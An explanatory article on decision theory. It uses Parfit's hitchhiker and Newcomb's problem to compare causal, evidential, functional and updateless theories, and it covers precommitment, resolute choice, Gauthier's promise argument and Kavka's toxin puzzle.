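# How Functional and Updateless Decision Theories Answer Parfit's Hitchhiker and the Problem of Self-Modification

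## Parfit's desert case and the basic terms of decision theory

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among acts given what it believes and wants. A traveller whose car has broken down in a desert will die unless a passing driver takes him to town. He can pay for the ride only after he arrives, and nobody can make him pay then. The driver reads faces well and helps only people who would pay. If the traveller follows either of the two standard theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT), he would keep his money in town, so the driver sees that he wouldn't pay and leaves him to die.

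Defenders of the standard theories can reply that the traveller reasons well but is in a situation that rewards people who reason badly. Other theorists have proposed replacements, such as functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), whose followers pay and survive. The case also bears on self-modification, in which an agent replaces its own decision procedure with another. A traveller who expects to be stranded in the desert has good reason to turn himself into someone who pays, which is awkward for the theory of rational choice he started with.

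### Parfit's version

The British philosopher Derek Parfit published the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on what he called the Self-interest Theory. This theory holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit asked whether someone who always acted on that aim could still do badly by it.

Parfit imagines that his car breaks down as he drives through a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers her a great reward to rescue him. He cannot pay her now, but he promises to pay when they reach his home. Parfit supposes that he is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly: "Either a blush, or my tone of voice, always gives me away." He also supposes that he knows he is "never self-denying", his term for a person who never does what he believes will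 be worse for himself. Paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he will break the promise. The stranger can see that he knows this, and she leaves him there.

Parfit argued that the traveller cannot save his life by simply deciding to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make that decision, the traveller must believe that he will stop being never self-denying, and Parfit stipulates that he would believe this only if it were true. So a traveller who can promise sincerely is already a different sort of person from the one in the story. Parfit concluded that it would be better for the traveller to be trustworthy, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, but he did not conclude that the Self-interest Theory is false.

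### The version with numbers

Most later discussion uses a retelling by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his 2009 forum post *Timeless Decision Theory*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions, and the ride costs $100, paid from a cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the now-standard figures in *Functional Decision Theory*: the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. They also changed Parfit's question from what sort of person it is good to be in the desert to what the traveller should do once he has safely reached the cash machine in town.

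If the 99% holds in both directions, the driver believes an honest promise 99 times in 100 and sees through a false one equally often. A traveller who would pay then has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A traveller who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. At these stakes, the traveller who would pay does better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, makes the point without the arithmetic, saying that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough, provided the traveller values the change in his chance of survival at more than $1,000.

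A blush matters to the driver only as evidence of what the traveller will do in town. If she expected him to change his mind on the way, his sincerity in the desert would not persuade her to drive him. Decision theorists use the word *predictor* for anything that, like this driver, acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

### What the case assumes

The puzzle arises only if the payment is a pure loss of $1,000 when the traveller makes it. Four assumptions ensure this, and the puzzle disappears if any of them fails by a large enough margin.

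The driver has no way to enforce payment. In Yudkowsky's retelling, she says that she doesn't want the bother of small claims court. If she were willing to sue, and the suit would cost the traveller more than $1,000, it would be cheaper for him to pay, and even a perfectly selfish traveller could sincerely promise to do so. Reputation gives him no reason to pay either, because nobody in town will ever hear what he did. If they would, and their distrust would cost him more than $1,000 in lost business, he would pay out of self-interest.

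The traveller also feels no guilt and has no affection for the driver. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that most readers would keep the promise out of honesty, and asks them to set honesty aside. A traveller who would give more than $1,000 to avoid a guilty conscience would simply prefer to pay. Finally, the two meet only once. If he crossed the desert every month and she were always the only driver on the road, refusing to pay today could mean no rescue next month, and that rescue is worth a thousand times the fare.

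Real promises almost never meet all four conditions, so most people's strong feeling that the traveller should pay calls for some caution. The feeling may come from ordinary life, where guilt and gossip are always possible. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think he should pay, suspect that the story's moral overtones affect people's reactions, since refusing means betraying someone who saved your life. Theory has to answer whether he should pay when these influences are removed.

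### Utility, probability and intervention

A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The dollar figures above are utilities, so the $1,000,000 measures how much the traveller minds dying. A *probability*, or credence, is the agent's degree of confidence that something is true. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act.

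The trouble starts with that last "if". Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam, with these utilities:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying *dominates* studying because it has the higher utility in each column, whether the student passes or fails. But she should still study, because she is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

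The 0.9 in this sum is a *conditional probability*, written P(pass | study) and defined as the probability that she studies and passes, divided by the probability that she studies. It is how confident she would be of passing if she learned that she studies. Conditional probabilities reflect evidence, and one thing can be evidence for another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although the first toss does not affect the second.

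In another version of the student's story, she sat the exam yesterday and is deciding whether to spend tonight going over her notes. The utilities are the same as before. Diligent students tend to pass, and they also tend to go over their notes afterwards, so her conditional probabilities could still be 0.9 and 0.2. But she has already handed in her answers. Theorists represent this with a *causal intervention*, in which one imagines setting the act by hand, letting everything it causes adjust, and leaving the rest alone. Under an intervention, her probability of having passed is the same whether or not she opens her notes, so going over them is worse than taking the night off, by 4 if she passed and by 6 if she failed.

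### The two standard theories

EDT is the rule that one should choose the act that gives the highest expected utility when one conditions on performing it. CDT is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the two side by side:

$$U_{\text{EDT}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, u(o[a,s])$$

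$$U_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid do(a))\, u(o[a,s])$$

Here *a* is an act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, *o*[*a*, *s*] is the outcome of that act in that state, and *u* is its utility. The expression *do*(*a*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention and is the only difference between the two formulas. Some philosophers instead write CDT using probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions of CDT agree wherever a case meets their background assumptions.

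On the night before the exam, the formulas give the same answer because studying helps cause a pass. On the night after, a student who follows CDT rests, while one who follows EDT studies because learning that she had studied would be good news about her result. That looks silly, but EDT's defenders have a reply called the tickle defence. The student can already feel how strong her urge to study is. Once she takes that into account, she learns nothing more about her diligence from opening her notes, so EDT also allows her to rest. Philosophers dispute how widely this reply applies.

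### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

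| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT conditions on each act. Given that she one-boxes, the closed box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 at one point.) Given that she two-boxes, the probability is 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

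A follower of CDT instead treats her choice as an intervention. The contents of the boxes were fixed before she began to choose, so the closed box has the same probability *p* of being full whichever act she chooses. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. She therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor very probably predicted this, she very probably gets $1,000.

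One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Two-boxers answer that those people had better options to begin with. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. He also retells an argument that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend who wants you to do well can see into the closed box. Whatever she sees, she will tell you to take both boxes, so you know her advice without asking.

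Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and sides with CDT. The problem does not need a near-perfect predictor, because at these stakes EDT favours one box once accuracy passes 50.05%. Neal describes predictors that could do well enough with present-day methods and ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose, and argues that two-boxing is plainly right against them. He thinks near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. A chooser who might herself be the simulation has a causal influence on what the box contains, so CDT then leads to one-boxing too.

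A *Newcomblike problem* is a decision in which something the agent cannot causally affect still varies with what the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem this is the content of the closed box, and in Parfit's desert case it is the rescue. The ride is over by the time the traveller stands at the cash machine, yet travellers who would pay get rides and those who would not pay mostly don't. The agent in Newcomb's problem chooses without knowing what is in the closed box, while the traveller already knows that he is safe. For that reason, an agent who follows EDT wins the million in Newcomb's problem but does no better in the desert than one who follows CDT.

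The theories that aim to do better began on internet forums. Yudkowsky announced a "timeless decision theory" in the 2009 post and set it out at length a year later in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010). Wei Dai's August 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, became the starting point of UDT, on which an agent chooses the best complete plan by its prior beliefs and then follows it whatever it observes. FDT followed in 2017, with the long paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and a shorter one by Levinstein and Soares, which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. On FDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

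## Why causal decision theory leaves the traveller in the desert

A traveller who follows CDT dies in the desert because of a choice he expects to make in town, so the reasoning is easiest to follow backwards, from the cash machine to when the driver looks at his face. Decision theorists call this the sophisticated approach to a series of choices. The agent works out what he would do at the last stage and takes that as given when he evaluates the stage before it. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, notes that almost everyone finds this more reasonable than the "myopic" alternative.

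### From the cash machine back to the desert

At the cash machine, the traveller can pay, which costs him $1,000, or walk away, which costs him nothing. The rescue is over, and neither act has any influence on it:

$$P(\text{rescued} \mid do(\text{pay})) = P(\text{rescued} \mid do(\text{refuse})) = 1$$

Paying therefore has an expected utility of −1,000, and refusing has 0. In Yudkowsky's description, the traveller reasons that nothing he does in the city can physically cause him to be back in the desert, so he leaves without paying.

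While still in the desert, the traveller correctly predicts that he will refuse to pay. He knows what he wants and how he reasons, and he will learn nothing on the drive that would make paying worthwhile.

The traveller can't honestly promise the driver that he'll pay, but by CDT's standard he should lie and say he will. If he admits that he wouldn't pay, she leaves and he loses $1,000,000. If he lies, she misses the lie one time in a hundred, which reduces his expected loss to $990,000.

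The other 99 times, the driver catches him, correctly concludes that she wouldn't get her $1,000, and drives off.

By CDT's standards, the traveller makes no mistake. In town he would choose the act with the better effects. In the desert he correctly predicts that choice and says whatever is most useful given that prediction. He would gladly bind himself to pay, but the story gives him no way to do so.

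A critic could answer that the traveller's mistake is to combine promising with refusing to pay. Before the driver looks at his face, planning to promise and then pay has far better effects than planning to promise and then refuse, because a traveller who was sure to pay would look honest. Even CDT would favour paying if he could choose a whole plan in the desert and be certain of carrying it out.

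Schwarz, who defends CDT, generally answers such complaints by arguing that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of him and should treat his own future acts like the acts of another person. A plan that his later self won't carry out is not one of his options, however good it would be. Schwarz accepts that this has odd results. In an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, an agent plays Newcomb's problem for $100 and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, she takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, which should bring her $125. She does this even though she knows that taking both boxes and betting the other way would have brought her $175. Schwarz doesn't think this is a flaw, because she never controls both choices at once.

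This answer is harder to defend in the desert case than in Ahmed's bet. The man in the desert wants exactly what the man in town will want and knows precisely how he will reason, so it is odd to treat them as separate agents who can't cooperate. But if the traveller has no control in the desert over what he does in town, the causal theorist is right that "promise and pay" was never one of his options.

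### Payers, refusers and the accuracy of the driver

To find how accurate the driver must be for payers to do better than refusers, let *r* be the probability that she reads a traveller correctly, whether he is honest or lying. A payer loses $1,000 if she reads him correctly and his life if she doesn't. A refuser loses his life if she reads him correctly and nothing if she doesn't.

$$L_{\text{pay}} = 1{,}000\,r + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r)$$

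$$L_{\text{refuse}} = 1{,}000{,}000\,r$$

Payers do better when the first loss is smaller than the second, which gives

$$r > \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.50025$$

or about 50.03%. A driver who only tossed a coin would be right half the time, so she needs to be very slightly better than that. If she is right three times in five, a payer expects to lose $400,600 and a refuser $600,000.

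The threshold is so low because the fare is tiny compared with the traveller's life. For a fare *c* and a life worth *v*, the same steps give *r* > *v* / (2*v* − *c*), and the driver has to be better at her job as the fare rises:

| Fare, with life worth $1,000,000 | Accuracy above which payers do better |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.03% |
| $100,000 | 52.6% |
| $500,000 | 66.7% |
| $900,000 | 90.9% |

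The driver also does not have to be equally good at spotting honesty and lies. If she believes 91% of honest promises and 90% of false ones, a payer expects to lose $90,910, compared with $100,000 for a refuser. At the original fare, payers do better whenever she is more likely to believe an honest promise than a false one by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

So the objection that nobody reads faces with 99% accuracy fails. Lewis (1979) also called extreme reliability inessential to Newcomb's problem. The desert case does need some connection between how the traveller would act in town and how he appears to the driver. Without one, refusers do slightly better, because they get just as many rides and never pay for them.

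Once in town, a follower of CDT refuses to pay whether the driver is a nearly infallible predictor or a hopeless one, because *r* isn't part of his calculation at the cash machine.

### Why evidential decision theory refuses too

Travellers who follow EDT also die in the desert, even though EDT does not share CDT's rule that only causal effects count. That rule alone therefore does not explain why travellers who follow CDT die.

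Suppose an evidential traveller had to decide whether to pay without knowing whether the driver had rescued him. His probability of rescue is 0.99 conditional on paying and 0.01 conditional on refusing. Paying is then worth −$10,990 and refusing −$990,000, so he would pay, for the same reason that he takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

At the cash machine, however, he knows that he is in town. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for EDT, the agent conditions on everything he has observed as well as on the act. The probabilities that matter are now these:

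$$P(\text{rescued} \mid \text{in town}, \text{pay}) = P(\text{rescued} \mid \text{in town}, \text{refuse}) = 1$$

Learning that he pays can't be good news about the rescue, because he already knows he has been rescued. It would only tell him that he is $1,000 poorer, so under EDT he refuses. This depends on his being certain of the rescue. If refusing raised his probability that the town was a hallucination and he was still dying of thirst by more than about one in a thousand, EDT would favour paying.

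The same reversal occurs in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential agent who sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this, so the agent nearly always finds the second box empty.

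Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and takes the blindfold into account. If the agent wears it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box, and expects $990,000. Without it, she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid accurate information she could have had for free. Yudkowsky and Soares count this heavily against EDT, since economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off.

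Ignoring the fact that he has reached town would not save the follower of CDT. Suppose that at the cash machine he gives his rescue some probability *p* instead. Paying still has no effect on *p*. It costs him $1,000 if he is in town and nothing if he isn't, so its expected value is *p* × $1,000 lower than that of refusing.

| | He treats being in town as settled | He sets the observation aside |
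|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT | Refuses | Pays |

Updating on the observation is the only problem for EDT. A follower of CDT has a second problem, because he treats the driver's forecast as independent of what he does, even when he doesn't know what she forecast.

### The causal theorist's defence

Causal theorists know that travellers who pay outlive those who refuse, but deny that this counts against refusing. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. If the traveller paid, he would be $1,000 poorer and no safer. Refusing therefore dominates paying, and would still do so if he had forgotten how he got to town. If he paid, he would knowingly break the rule that Schwarz identifies as the principle behind this reasoning: you should not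 choose an act if you know it would make you worse off than some identifiable alternative.

The deaths of refusers invite an objection like the taunt that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem ought to be rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". By the time they chose, there was no million to take, because the predictor had kept it for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis quoted the moral that Gibbard and Harper had drawn, that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be rewarded. On this view, the driver rescues people who would irrationally throw away $1,000 in town, so the refuser is unlucky to meet her but doesn't choose badly.

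James Joyce, another causal theorist, made the defence more personal in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like her. Joyce argued that Rachel can say yes without admitting that she chose wrongly. Rachel knew she was the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it too, so $1,000 was the most she could get. When she wishes to be Irene's type, she is wishing for Irene's options.

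A disposition can be worth having even if acting on it would be foolish. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks withholding the coconut would plainly be irrational, even though the disposition to withhold it was worth acquiring.

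This example is a stronger objection to paying than cases in which someone gains by going mad, because ignoring threats is the very behaviour that was supposed to deter the bomber. But it is persuasive partly because the stakes differ. Withholding the coconut means death, while paying the driver costs a thousandth of what the ride was worth. Parfit allowed that standing by a disposition that has brought gains has some appeal when the disposition is to keep promises. He still held that people can sometimes gain by breaking a promise secretly and quickly, and that it would then be better for them to lose their trustworthiness just long enough to do so.

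*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) gives causal theorists a way to keep some link between being rational and being rich. Gallow's two-boxer, Chloe, concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it. By that standard, the traveller who pays was saved by the driver's belief that he would pay, and paying in town only loses him $1,000.

Lewis doubted that his defence of two-boxing would move a committed one-boxer. Under EDT, an agent's firm expectation that a million comes with one of her choices makes that choice rational. She therefore can't consistently expect, as she chooses, that the predictor has favoured the choice she regards as irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff. The desert case is more awkward for evidential theorists, because under EDT the traveller should refuse to pay once he is in town, and they can see in advance that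 the driver will leave such people behind. An evidential theorist who thinks it right to refuse has to say that the driver rewards irrationality, a reply one-boxers have always found unconvincing from two-boxers.

### What the driver responds to

Critics of the defence reply that the driver does not care which theory of rationality anyone holds. Yudkowsky can imagine a being who rewards people for carrying a certain gene, or for picking an option because it comes last in the alphabet. Such a being would be rewarding something other than good choices. But Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she punishes two-boxers, not rational agents as such.

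Parfit's driver also cares only about whether a traveller would pay, whatever his reasons. She would pick up a man who pays out of superstition, or one who has misread CDT and thinks it tells him to pay. If she turned travellers away because she disliked their philosophy, even though they would pay, the causal theorist could fairly complain that the test was rigged.

The reply refutes the suggestion that the driver has singled out followers of CDT for bad treatment, but it doesn't show that paying is rational. A causal theorist can agree that she responds only to the predicted act and still hold that paying is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this begs the question against a theory on which paying is rational. They are right, but inferring that paying is rational because she rewards it would also beg the question. Each side can also cite a comparison in its favour. Payers do better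 among everyone who meets the driver, while refusers are always $1,000 ahead among those who reach town. The dispute over how to choose between such measures extends well beyond this case.

Yudkowsky says that Rachel envies Irene only her choice, and that she can copy a choice, unlike a gene: "Just do the act you envy." In Newcomb's problem Rachel could follow this advice immediately, since she has the closed box in front of her and doesn't know what is in it. The traveller can't, because while he is in the desert envying the payers, there is no cash machine at which to do what they do. If he is lucky enough to reach one, he is already as safe as they are and still has his $1,000, so he no longer has any reason to envy them.

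## Keeping an unenforceable promise by binding, character or resolve

In the desert, the traveller can foresee that he will refuse to pay once he is in town, so he has reason to look for a way to change that now. He might arrange to be worse off if he refuses, or turn himself into someone who hates breaking his word. Either way, he could go on following CDT. Some philosophers think he needs neither, because a rational person can make a good plan and stick to it.

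### Contracts and pledges

A *precommitment* is a step taken now that guarantees a later act or penalizes failing to do it. The economist Thomas Schelling made such steps a central topic of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He observed that the right to be sued is valuable because people are more willing to do business with someone whose promises they can enforce.

Suppose the traveller wears a ring worth $1,500 to him and nothing to anyone else, and the driver can hold it until he pays. At the cash machine, refusing would cost him $1,500 and paying would cost $1,000, so a follower of CDT would pay. He would then get the ring back, so the pledge itself would cost him nothing.

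He would also pay up to $979,010 for a contract that made his payment certain, because it would reduce his expected loss from the liar's $990,000 to the honest payer's $10,990. If the driver could read the contract instead of his face, the hitchhiker would lose only the fare, and the contract would be worth $989,000 to him.

The traveller has nothing to pledge and the driver has no way to enforce a contract, so the traveller can't make a binding promise to pay. Some defenders of standard decision theory think this inability is the whole problem. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations, and that this is no fault in the agents.

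In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any single piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

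Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He rejects the principle because adding a way to bind oneself changes the problem. A contract would save the traveller by changing his situation, just as a working car would.

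### Guilt, pride and concern for others

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt benefit the people who have them, because others can partly see these emotions and trust those people more. A traveller who would suffer $1,500 worth of guilt for cheating the driver pays for the same reason as one who has pledged a ring.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, recommends this approach to anyone who wants to design a successful agent. His example is a prisoner whose clone is under arrest with her. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she never does worse by staying silent, because their combined sentence is ten years if she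 confesses and either two or ten if she doesn't. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a follower of CDT who cares about others. He refers readers to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* for a fuller account of why such agents might thrive.

Caring equally about himself and the driver may not be enough to make the traveller pay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, staying silent reduces the prisoners' total sentence, but paying the fare only moves $1,000 from one person to another. If a dollar is worth as much to the driver as to the traveller, and he cares about them both equally, he is indifferent between paying and refusing. To prefer paying, he must care about keeping the promise itself, or be grateful enough to value her $1,000 above his own.

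Such feelings also have to fit the situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is exactly equivalent to the desert case, since in both the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving the benefit. But taking both boxes cheats nobody, so Schwarz's caring agent still takes them. Schwarz replies that such situations practically never arise. That seems reasonable as advice about designing agents for ordinary life, but it doesn't help someone who is facing the boxes.

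Relying on character also doesn't help a traveller who has the wrong feelings when the driver arrives. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit lists ways people can change their motives, such as developing habits, moving house, changing jobs, reading certain books and having children, but all of them take time. The purely selfish traveller has an excellent reason to want a conscience, but he can't acquire one by wanting it. The guilty traveller's example also doesn't settle whether the selfish traveller should pay once he reaches town, because the guilty traveller loses more by refusing than by paying.

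### Rational irrationality

Parfit held that it would be rational for the selfish traveller to make himself trustworthy before the journey, but that paying would still be irrational. He saw no contradiction, because being rational is not an aim in itself under the Self-interest Theory. If a disposition never to be self-denying makes someone's life go worse, then under the theory he should get rid of it if he can, even though it is the most rational disposition by the theory's own standard.

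Parfit illustrates this with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill his children if he refuses. The police are too far away to arrive in time. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so the robber can see that threats are useless. While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them.

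In his later reply to the philosopher David Gauthier, Parfit added that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The robber would be convinced without the mad acts, so they have no good effects. Burning the manuscripts is therefore not rational, even though taking the drug was.

Parfit's view explains why paying can look both wise and foolish, but it requires the traveller to become disposed to do something he thinks irrational. Some people may be unable to do this while they believe the Self-interest Theory. Parfit says they should then make themselves believe a different theory if they can, which is close to rewriting their own decision procedure.

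### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists had found a similar problem in people whose tastes change. In the 1950s Robert Strotz studied consumers who make a plan and later no longer want to follow it. In the 1970s Peter Hammond distinguished naive choosers, who ignore such changes, from sophisticated ones, who plan around them. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another kind, the resolute chooser, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

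| Chooser | In the desert | In town |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Adopts the plan "promise and pay" and expects to follow it | Thinks again and refuses |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that he will refuse | Refuses |
| Resolute | Adopts the plan "promise and pay" | Pays because that was the plan |

The naive traveller does best if the driver detects only whether he believes his own promise, because he keeps both his life and his $1,000. In Parfit's story, however, the traveller can't be naive, because he knows he never does what will be worse for him.

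The traveller who reasoned backward in the previous section was sophisticated, and he died. The resolute traveller survives without needing a ring, a contract or a conscience to make him pay. Unlike the trustworthy traveller, he doesn't regard paying as irrational.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem as a gap between choosing a plan and carrying it out. The gap can remain even when the traveller's basic desires stay the same, he learns from evidence in the normal way and he knows that he will choose rationally. Schwarz accepts the gap on the ground that nobody directly controls his future acts. A defender of resolute choice needs to explain what reason the traveller has, once in town, to do what he planned.

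### Gauthier's argument from the best plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tries to supply that reason with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone, but once the neighbour has helped him, the farmer would only lose by returning the help. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. He is in the same position as the traveller, except that he needs help with a harvest rather than a rescue.

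The farmer would do best if he sincerely promised to help, got his crops in and then broke his word. This could happen, since people change their minds, but he can't plan to do it, because his promise is sincere only if he intends to keep it. The best plan he can choose is to promise and then help.

To make the promise, the farmer has to believe that he will have sufficient reason to keep it. This rests on a principle that MacIntosh (2022) lists among those Gauthier uses, that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. If the farmer judges every act by its effects from that moment on, he can't expect this, so he harvests alone. His life then goes worse, even though his only aim was to make it go well.

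Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the acts they make possible. A way of deliberating that allows sincere promises serves the farmer's aim better than one that prevents them. If an act is rational whenever the best way of deliberating leads to it, then returning the help is rational, even though the farmer knows that doing so will make the rest of his life go slightly worse.

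For Gauthier, the traveller need keep a promise only if keeping it leaves him better off than making no promise would have. In the desert, keeping it loses him $1,000, while making no promise would have lost him $1,000,000, so he should pay. This holds even if he learns that the driver would have accepted $500. But if he learns that a free bus came past five minutes after she picked him up, he may refuse, because paying would leave him $1,000 worse off than if he had made no promise.

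This exception makes some useful promises impossible. In one of Gauthier's examples, getting help and returning it is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. A promise to return the help whatever happens has an expected value of 6.4, so it looks worth making. But in the unlucky case, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he would break it. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns the help, nothing if he doesn't, and 9 if there is no deal. A promise he will keep only 80% of the time is worth 8 to her, so she declines and he gets 5.

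Gauthier once held that a person should carry out any commitment that was reasonable when he made it, as long as he is in the situation he envisaged. That would have allowed the farmer to make the risky promise. He gave this view up because it would require someone who had reasonably threatened mutual disaster, expecting the threat to work, to bring the disaster about if it failed. He suggested that a general policy of keeping promises or enforcing threats could justify some individual losses if the policy still left the person better off overall. But he admitted that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's life goes best from every point in time.

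### Whether the reason survives

The main objection to Gauthier is that the reason for the plan has lapsed by the time the farmer must act, because he has already had the help he wanted with his harvest. Gauthier replies that a farmer who expected to think this way could not have promised sincerely. This shows that the farmer has to believe he will have sufficient reason to return the help, but not that the belief is true.

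Parfit makes the same point with a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. Gauthier accepted that such beliefs would be useful but false. Parfit also denies that the later act helps the policy succeed. In his view, the farmer needed only to intend to help, and the help he gives afterwards is an unwelcome side effect.

Gauthier thinks this relies on a mistaken comparison between acts and beliefs. A belief can be useful and false because truth is a standard independent of how we reason. He denies that acts have such a standard, and concludes that the best way of deliberating settles which acts are rational. He grants that his opponent's view is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating and thinks we should prefer an account that avoids this. A causal theorist can reply that deliberation sometimes is self-defeating when other people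 can see how we deliberate, and the harvest story doesn't settle which of them is right.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), tests these answers without a promise or a rescuer. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before it is time to drink. You are free to change your mind after that.

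You would be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you expect not to drink it, you don't intend to drink it, so you fail the scan. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intentions as evidence constrains beliefs.

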